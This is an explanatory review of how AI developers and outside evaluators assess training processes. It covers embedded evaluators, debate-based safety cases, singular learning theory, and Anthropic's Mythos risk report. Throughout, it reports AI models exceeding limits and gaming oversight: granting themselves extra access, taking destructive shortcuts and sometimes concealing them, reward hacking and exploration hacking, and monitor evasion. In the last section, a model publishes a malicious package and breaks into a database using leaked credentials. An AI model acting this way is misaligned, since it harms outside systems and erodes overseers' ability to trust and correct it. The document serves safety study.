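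### METR at Anthropic

Some developers have begun to bring evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

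Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine this information in private and publish their reasoned conclusions. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. To catch errors like the exposed chains of thought, they would need to understand the systems better than the company, which did not notice that problem for some time.

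Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. This power proved important in METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

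A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the redacted information was commercially very sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

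This arrangement is still better than a company's unsupported word, because METR has seen the evidence and does not need Anthropic's approval for its conclusions. But outsiders cannot check how METR drew those conclusions from the evidence. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have interpreted it differently.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

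OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that will work with the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

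Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, had already argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model might already have caused harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it, and no test of the final version can reveal these.

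Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, whether evaluations can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Their access includes training data, intermediate versions of models and records of interventions in training. OpenAI's accidental grading had raised the same questions about incentives and detectable reasoning.

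*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction on what employees say matters particularly for the fidelity premise, because when someone signs for a check that nobody carried out, the records look normal, and a conversation with an engineer may be the only way to find out.

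METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

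*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, due to start in early December 2026. Transluce will see raw chains of thought, safety documents and many training transcripts, but it does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined.

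The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The public may therefore learn nothing from the pilot about an unreleased model, even one that writes code for OpenAI or produces training data for its successors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Transluce has the right to publish refusals, which gives readers at least some basis for doing the same.

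### Compliance, rigour and effectiveness

Even an assessor with full access has to decide what to ask about a rule. *Compliance* is whether the developer followed it, *rigour* is how thoroughly the developer carried it out and checked it, and *effectiveness* is whether following it achieves its purpose. The rule that graders must not read chains of thought illustrates all three.

Anthropic failed to comply when its reward code received the reasoning in 8 per cent of episodes. Rigour can differ even between two companies that comply. One may just tell its engineers to hide the reasoning from graders, while the other tests every training task by altering the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. If neither makes a mistake, both have followed the rule, but only the company that ran the tests has good grounds for saying so.

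A company could fully follow a rule against grading a model's reasoning and still find the rule ineffective. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the output of earlier ones, so a new model can inherit their habits of concealment. Rewarding only a model's answers can also change how it writes its reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Anthropic describes a similar kind of inheritance in Mythos Preview, which was trained early on with transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, including some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

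Auditors can check compliance from logs, and they can judge rigour by examining the developer's checks or planting an error to see whether anyone finds it. Effectiveness depends on how the model behaves, and auditors have the least evidence about that. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but an auditor who confirms that a company ran every test it promised may still be unable to tell whether training simply taught the model to pass them.

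## Arguments from the design of training

A developer can follow a training rule exactly without knowing whether it works. Knowing that requires an explanation of why this kind of training should produce the intended behaviour. In ordinary software, engineers can read that explanation in the design. Researchers have tried to construct a similar explanation for trained models.

### Understanding as the basis of assurance

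The most demanding standard for such an explanation is the dependability perspective, described in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). It requires near-complete understanding of how a system's critical parts work, what hazards they create, and how the design removes or limits those hazards. Engineers must check each stage of development against the one before, and must also show that anything in the implementation beyond what the requirements specify does no unacceptable harm. For example, developers who need only the trigonometric functions from a software library usually install the whole library.

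Nearly everything in a large language model is surplus of this kind. The truck company may want a model only to answer drivers' questions, but the model also contains whatever else it learned from an enormous body of text. Nobody can list all of that, let alone show that it is harmless.

Understanding also gives assessors the prior confidence they need to learn much from a run of successful tests. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and then sees it run for *n* hours without failure, can expect about 10*n* more hours without failure. Testing for 10,000 hours could then justify a first year of 100,000 hours in service, and that year's record could help to justify the next. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to systems built with machine learning, because the initial confidence has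 to come from traditional assurance.

Their solution is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler components that check or limit what it does. The truck company could add a laser scanner that cuts the power whenever anything comes within two metres, whatever the neural network reports. Guards are harder to build when they also need machine learning to perceive the world. A guard for a model that writes research papers would have to recognise a subtly false result, which may take as much ability as producing a true one.

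### Training stories

In a 2021 essay, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a format, called a training story, for explaining why training should work. Its training goal describes how the finished model should work internally and why such a model would be desirable. Its training rationale explains why training should produce that model. The rationale covers the constraints any model must satisfy to score well, and the reasons to expect the intended model rather than another that also satisfies them.

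Hubinger tests both parts for safety and for practicality.

| Part | Safety | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Would a model that worked this way be safe? | Would it be capable enough to be worth using? |
| Training rationale | Will training produce this model and not another that scores as well? | Can the developer afford to train this way? |

Suppose the truck company wants a model that answers drivers' questions from the manual. The model should look for the answer on the page it receives, and say it does not know if the answer is missing. Such a model is safe only if the manual is correct, and useful only if the manual covers most of what drivers ask. The engineers collect 5,000 questions, each with the relevant page. For 1,000 of these questions, they delete the paragraph containing the answer and mark "I don't know" as the correct response.

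A model can score perfectly by looking for the answer on the page, or by learning that pages with a deleted paragraph are short and admitting ignorance whenever it sees a short page. A model that relies on page length will invent an answer when a driver asks about something that a long page doesn't mention. The rationale therefore fails its safety test, because nothing in the training favours the intended model, which looks for the answer, over the one that relies on page length.

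The engineers can repair this by replacing each deleted paragraph with an irrelevant one of the same length. Ordinary process records might not have revealed the problem, because the labels were correct, the data included unanswerable questions, and a model that measured page length would also pass a test on pages prepared in the same way. Writing a training story helps engineers look for shortcuts, but they may still miss some.

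The goal deserves as much scrutiny as the rationale. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents that software did cause to mistakes in deciding what the requirements should be.

### The debate game

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to argue from the design of a model's training that the model is safe, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their safety case (an assurance case about safety) concerns a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. The agent might work for 12 hours and return something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

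People may be unable to judge such a paper directly, so they train the agent through a debate between two AI players. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and breaks it down in the same way. This repeats until the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person, or a model that imitates human judgement, to decide.

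Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define the rewards. Apart from a weight that grows as the debate goes on, the prover earns

*a*(*m* − *p*)

in each round, and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the current claim. To find *m*, the rules draw answers to the subclaims at random from the estimator's own probabilities, and *m* is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover sets *a* to 1 if it bets that *p* is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right.

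Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.3, but gives each of the three subclaims it depends on an independent probability of 0.9. The claim is then true with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, so a prover that bets "too low" can expect to gain about 0.43. The estimator has to be consistent to avoid such losses, and the human verdict in the last round ties its probabilities to the truth.

This design addresses a weakness in earlier debate games, in which the opponent chose which subclaim to attack. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but there is no known quick way to find its factors. A dishonest player can claim that the number is prime and divide the argument into many subclaims, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. One subclaim is false, but the honest opponent cannot find it and loses. In the new game, the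 estimator can lower its probabilities for all the subclaims. To exploit that, the prover would have to know which probabilities are wrong, and it cannot find the factor either.

The estimator can use the same tactic against honest arguments if they are fragile. The proof therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error at each step could add up to certain failure.

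### What the proof requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, when neither player can gain much by changing its strategy, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument must be stable. Both conditions may fail on at most a fraction

ε/ρ^(*d*+1)

of questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate. The same expression limits how much either player could still gain by changing strategy.

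For 95 per cent accuracy, ε is 0.01. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, the limit is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004. Each condition must therefore hold on all but about 4 questions in 100,000. Training must also bring the players within 0.00004 of their best possible rewards, where the final round alone can be worth up to 1. Training might work under looser conditions, but the proof would not cover it.

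An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. An assessor who relies on a theorem about training should therefore want independent experts to check it, much as an assessor of ordinary software would ask who checked a formal proof.

### From good play to safety

Buhl and colleagues make four main claims: that training has taught the agent to play the game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low in use, and that a low error rate is safe enough. The table divides these into smaller premises and shows how much support each has.

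| Premise | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Players with realistic computing power can play well | Theorem on the debate game | Proved, under conditions |
| Training has settled down | Rewards stop improving and outputs look reasonable | Can be observed |
| It has settled on the best strategies | Early ideas for detecting strategies the agent never tried | Assumed |
| Good play gives the same answers as a debate that explores every branch | Theorem on the debate game | Proved, under conditions |
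| A debate that explores every branch gives true answers | Theoretical arguments and trials of human judges | Partly empirical, largely assumed |
| Arguments about real research questions are stable | None yet | Assumed |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training with the same game | Follows from the design if the earlier premises hold |
| A low error rate cannot cause a disaster | Experts' analysis of possible attacks | Assumed for this use |

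A training log is most likely to be misleading about the third premise. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent tries. An agent that uses a better strategy in an average of one attempt per million has a 90 per cent chance of never using it in 100,000 attempts, in which case training cannot reward it. An agent might also deliberately avoid a strategy so that training does not reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. In both cases, the reward levels off just as it would if the agent had found the best strategy.

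One check they suggest is to hold the prover fixed while training the estimator further. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and regard this as a major gap.

The company keeps debating the agent's actions and answers during use and regularly retrains it with the same rewards. If the agent starts to behave differently in its new surroundings, this retraining corrects it. The seventh premise therefore does not depend on the agent having a lasting disposition to be honest. The agent can still do harm before it is corrected, so the argument works only where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster.

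A low average error rate gives less protection if the errors cluster. Suppose successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions in a run of 500, and the agent's error rate is 1 per cent. If errors occur independently, about three runs in ten million will contain 20 or more. But an agent that concentrates its bad actions could commit 20 in every fourth run and none in the others, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to make coordination between runs harder, but they acknowledge that copies of the same agent might still coordinate.

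They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because developers often use them to justify a finished system, whereas established industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies less to the debate case, which covers both the design of training and continued training while the system is in use. However, its hazard analysis is narrow, because it identifies sabotage, malicious code and escape as threats but works through only sabotage.

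### Tests of debate in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a simpler debate on competition-style mathematics. One player solved a problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did so about 90 per cent of the time, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

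These results support the idea that debate can improve the incentives in training, but they also show that players can play well and still give many wrong answers. Both players seemed to stop improving about 40 per cent of the way through training, when a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Many of the problems were probably too hard, since rewarding correct answers directly did only slightly better. But Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument would have to count every wrong answer as an error, however hard the problem.

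The critic did not become honest either. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably result in players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes.

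Debate does not always help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate, without any training, on five pairs of models solving code and logic problems. A critic made the weaker model a better judge in three pairs and had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A developer could measure both conditions before training. Elasky and colleagues regard the rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

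*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) is the only one of these studies to use the prover-estimator game, and it got poor results. It trained small Llama models on questions about long passages of text, with stronger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim. Models with 3 and 8 billion weights also failed to improve reliably.

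Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, but they do not consider the theory refuted. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and the prover barely changed during training. The experiment is better evidence that the equilibrium is hard to reach than that players who reached it would be dishonest. That difficulty is still a serious problem for the safety case, whose first claim is that training has reached the equilibrium.

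### How data shape internal structure

Debate concerns the rewards used in training and does not explain what happens inside the model. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment also requires understanding the model's internal structure. In their view, patterns in the training data shape the structures that form within a model, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. If engineers understood both steps, they could reason from a data set to the model's behaviour. Existing forecasts from training data rely mainly on statistical patterns in earlier results.

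Their main mathematical tool is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Suppose one region of settings contains a simple solution *u*, and another a complex solution *v* that fits the data slightly better. After *n* examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple one is approximately

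(λᵥ − λᵤ) log *n* − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ)*n*,

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A solution that keeps working when many of its weights change slightly has a low λ.

The first term favours the simple solution, and the second favours the more complex but more accurate one. Suppose the complex solution has a λ higher by 50 and a loss lower by 0.001. After 100,000 examples, the expression is about 576 − 100 = 476, which overwhelmingly favours the simple solution. After a million, it is about 691 − 1,000 = −309, which overwhelmingly favours the complex one. The preference switches at around 670,000 examples.

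Even when training data fully specifies the right behaviour, a model can learn a simpler and worse alternative. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this because human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, and a crude rule may satisfy most of the training examples. A reviewer who confirmed that every example was correct would have no reason to suspect the problem.

However, developers train frontier models by gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights. Most of the evidence connecting the two methods comes from small models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which models learned a simple statistical task. The models first approached a simple general solution and later switched to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks, as the formula would suggest.

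*Patterning* (2026) went further by using the theory to choose training data. On a balanced-brackets task, the researchers selected which of two algorithms a model would learn by targeting the algorithms' local learning coefficients. In a small language model, they also stunted one known internal structure and grew a similar one. These are the best results so far for designing behaviour through data, because the researchers used the theory to decide on the change before seeing its effect. But *Patterning* describes the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

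In November 2026 researchers were still working around that gap. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies a network at a given point in training through a "local Bayesian model", which covers only weights close to the network's current ones. This can help describe the solution that training reached, but it does not prove that training had to reach it.

### Different solutions that fit the same data

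Every argument from the design of training has to deal with the fact that very different internal solutions can fit the same data equally well, as with the model that reads the manual and the one that measures the page. Watanabe concludes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) that a weight in networks of this kind has no unique role, so even examining the weights cannot establish whether a model has learned what its designer intended. The random-seed experiments are also a practical warning, since models from the same recipe failed on different jailbreaks.

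Singular learning theory offers a partial reply, because it predicts which solution a learner will prefer. When two solutions fit the data equally well, their loss terms cancel and only the difference in complexity remains. The preference for the simpler one grows with every additional example. If measuring a page is simpler than reading it, another 50,000 questions of the same kind would strengthen the preference for measuring. The engineers need examples on which the two solutions give different answers, so they have to at least suspect what the unwanted solution is.

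Researchers who study models' internal workings hope to find such solutions directly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to the recognisable structures researchers have already found inside large models, though they accept that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. They answer critics who think trial and error is enough by arguing that engineers needed thermodynamics to make steam engines safe at higher pressures. The comparison is a good reason to look for a theory of training, but it isn't evidence that this one will work for frontier models. Reinforcement learning is particularly difficult to account for because the model's own actions change the data it learns from.

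Buhl and colleagues avoid much of the problem by not requiring training to produce any particular internal solution. They accept either an honest agent or one that merely gives correct answers while training continues, provided that it cannot do much harm before the next correction. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly use guards to limit what a badly understood component can do. Neither approach is enough when a single action could be disastrous, because a developer would then need a reason to believe that training had ruled out every solution that might take that action.

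## How one developer weighs its training process as evidence

No developer can yet prove that its training rules out dangerous behaviour, but each must still decide how much weight to give its training records as evidence. Anthropic does this publicly and in some detail in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The report considers whether the model, which Anthropic's staff use heavily, might contribute to serious harm later, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic separately assesses the probability that the model would attempt such an action and the probability that it would succeed if it tried.

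Training records help show whether the model would try. Anthropic combines them with alignment audits, pilot use by its staff, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly.

### Checks on training tasks

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a task with its tools, files and grader. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. For example, a prompt might ask for a short answer while the grader favours long ones. People design each environment for a stated purpose, so a reviewer can compare the environment with that purpose, much as the truck company's reviewer compared code with its design.

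These checks found many faults, which engineers fixed before training. But Anthropic has not measured how effective the checks are, and it knows they missed some faulty environments because the model later behaved in concerning ways while training on them.

A developer could use the faults found later to estimate how many its checks missed. Suppose the checks find 90 faulty environments and monitoring during training finds another 10. If monitoring catches nine in ten of the faults that reach it, about 11 got past the checks, which therefore found about 89 per cent of the total. The true share is lower if the same subtle faults tend to escape both methods. Engineers could get a more independent measure by planting faults and counting how many the checks find.

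Anthropic also searched for environments that might teach a model to seek power. Money, access and influence help with almost any ambitious goal, so a model trained to pursue such goals might learn to acquire them. The search asked two things about each environment:

- Does it reward goals that extend broadly into the real world, beyond the immediate task?
- Would gaining power, resources or influence help the model to earn a high reward?

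Repairing a faulty program would score low on both. A simulation in which the model runs a company and earns reward for its market share would score higher, at least on the second. No environment scored highly, and people who reviewed the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

This is fairly good evidence that training did not directly reward power-seeking, because reviewers can inspect the tasks without predicting how the model will generalise. It is weaker evidence that the model will not seek power. Anthropic acknowledges that rewarding long-range planning could in theory lead a model to seek power even if every rewarded outcome were harmless.

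### Monitoring during training

Anthropic uses an automated monitor to examine episodes during reinforcement learning, and it uses the same tools to filter fine-tuning data. While Mythos Preview was training, the monitor found reward hacks like those in earlier runs, as well as cases in which the model met an obstacle and gave itself more access to the system it was working in. Anthropic saw no clear deception, no very surprising actions unrelated to the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. It believes it reduced the direct effects of reward hacking but did not eliminate them.

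The value of finding no worse behaviour depends on what the monitor can detect. When Anthropic tested a key component of the monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the component detected about 90 per cent of them. A hack counted as detected if the component flagged it often enough that Anthropic would have treated it as a severe issue during training. The figure is therefore a share of hacks rather than episodes, and the monitor can miss many individual episodes of a hack it is counted as detecting.

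Some of the missed hacks looked much like ordinary work. The model might complete only the part of a task that the grader would check, for example, or state a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Even a 90 per cent detection rate leaves a good chance of missing something. If training contained 20 different hacks, and the monitor had an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting each, the chance of detecting them all would be

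0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 per cent. The rate could also be lower for hacks that nobody has thought of, since Anthropic could only test the monitor on hacks it knew about.

Repeated, deliberate disguise lowered detection further. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor, so they have no direct incentive to learn to evade it. This defence depends on the fidelity premise and would fail if the monitor's verdicts had inadvertently entered the reward, much as chains of thought did.

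### Process records as grounds for trusting evaluations

Facts about training also help an assessor decide whether to believe a model's test results. Habli and colleagues recommended a similar role for process evidence in ordinary software.

The main concern in this part of the report is "Goodharting", named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model trained on an alignment test might learn to pass it without behaving any better elsewhere. Developers could cause a similar problem without training on the test, if they kept adjusting the training until the score improved.

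Anthropic took several precautions against this. It excluded public test sets from the training data using canary strings, which are markers that identify test text. It did not build copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training, or train the model directly against its audits or monitors. The two exceptions to its rule against training on chains of thought were their accidental exposure to reward code and the use of filters that could read the reasoning in some fine-tuning data taken from earlier models.

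Fixing a problem that an evaluation has found is harder, because the developer has to train against the problem without training against the evaluation. Anthropic's solution resembles the usual division of machine learning data into training, validation and test sets.

Suppose staff find that a model deletes files it was not asked to touch. Engineers build a simple, fixed test that reproduces the problem and use it to compare remedies. They train the model on examples that differ from that test and do not consult the audits or monitors while developing the remedy. If the audits and monitors then detect less of the behaviour, the model has probably learned something more general than how to pass the test.

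Anthropic followed this approach when pilot users found early versions of Mythos Preview taking destructive shortcuts, giving themselves extra privileges and exceeding the scope of their tasks. It added training environments that penalised such behaviour, without imitating the internal settings where staff had seen it or tuning the environments against any evaluation. The model earned reward only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the task, so it had no incentive to find a less visible way of doing the same thing. Some environments began after the model had already misbehaved, and in these it learned to admit what it had done and avoid making matters worse.

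The company also left some known problems alone. For instance, it did not try to change how the model handles whistleblowing, because it had not studied the causes closely enough to choose a principled fix. A hasty fix might have made the evaluations less trustworthy, but an assessor who counted only the faults a developer had fixed would still hold this against the company.

On these grounds, Anthropic judges that there is a low risk that Mythos Preview overfitted its alignment evaluations. The precautions are a good reason to believe the scores reflect more than memorised answers. But the audits are not completely independent of training, because Anthropic acts on their results. Even choosing between finished versions can bias the scores. If five versions are equally well aligned and each audit score contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be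 about 1.2 points too favourable on average. An assessor could allow for this if the developer recorded how many versions it compared.

Keeping tests out of training also does not ensure they cover the right situations. The most concerning behaviour in the early pilot appeared when staff used the model for complex work, not in Anthropic's evaluations.

### A "moderately strong" verdict

Anthropic concludes that its training process provides "moderately strong" mitigation of the risks in the report. It gives three reasons, roughly in order of importance.

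1. At current levels of capability, the most concerning kinds of misalignment would leave detectable signs in the training data. The misbehaviour that monitoring found was not frequent or severe enough to lead to dangerous behaviour in use. Environment checks and inoculation prompting provide further protection.
2. The training environments do not reward the kind of power-seeking that would contribute much to the risks.
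3. Experience with earlier models suggests that similar training does not tend to produce models with coherent misaligned goals.

Anthropic qualifies the argument from detectable signs. It reports that it saw some misalignment during training and says it cannot rule out sources of misalignment that leave no trace in post-training data.

Anthropic calls these lines of evidence independent, but two of them share a weakness. The argument from detectable signs depends on current models revealing serious misalignment during training, and the argument from earlier models depends on those models having been unable to hide it during use. Both would be weaker if models were better at concealment than assumed. Suppose each argument fails for 10 per cent of dangerous models, making them look safe. If the failures were independent, both arguments would fail for 1 per cent of dangerous models. If half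 of each argument's failures came from concealment that defeated both, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Concealment is less of a problem for the evidence about power-seeking, because that evidence comes from inspecting the tasks.

Anthropic also does not attach a number to "moderately strong", so an assessor who wants to use it in Bayes' rule has to guess whether it means that the training process halves the risk or reduces it a hundredfold.

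Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview shows that monitoring can give some warning of a problem without revealing how serious it will be. When the company first deployed the model internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Staff then saw early versions take reckless measures to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently try to cover them up. Monitoring had already revealed loosely similar forms of reward hacking, but the system card says "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use."

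The report's overall conclusion, that the risk is very low but higher than for previous models, rests on audits and monitoring of actual use as well as training records. Audits and monitoring can reveal misalignment even if it left no sign during training. A reader who thinks "moderately strong" overrates the training evidence can therefore discount it and still give weight to the rest.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

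Later incidents allow a limited check on this kind of reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an internal research model. Mythos 5's conduct can show how well evidence from training and pre-release tests predicted what a model did, but it cannot directly confirm or refute the April verdict on Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 is a different model with its own training.

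In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies examining new packages. The model then used leaked credentials from one of these companies to enter its database.

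Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it saw was simulated. Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found that the model was reckless, meaning it was willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

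The incidents are consistent with one conclusion of the April report. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempts at concealment, so the incidents were not the kind of coherent misalignment that worried it most. But its pre-release audits had not revealed the potential for such severe misbehaviour. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

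The training records contained no clear warning either. Anthropic used an automated classifier to search for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. It also ran 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, and had another model grade the results.

| Model | Training episodes flagged, late in reinforcement learning | Average score in the scenarios (1 is best, 10 is worst) |
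|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | between about 4.7 and 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 1.6 |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate during training but did much worse in the scenarios than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same training rate but very different scores. The comparison is imperfect because each model trained on a different mix of environments and the episodes were milder than the incident. Even so, ranking these models by training rate would have badly misled an assessor.

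A more specific warning appeared in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000. In these episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most came from computer-use tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that its surroundings were simulated, so to recognise the warning, a reviewer would have had to realise that it might reach the same conclusion when connected to real systems. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may bias its models towards thinking they are in one.

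The rate of biased reasoning did not rise during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments did not directly encourage it. Anthropic found no single root cause in training, but it did identify a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse.

Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The first used a few early alignment environments, which reward behaviour such as accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. The second left them out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it.

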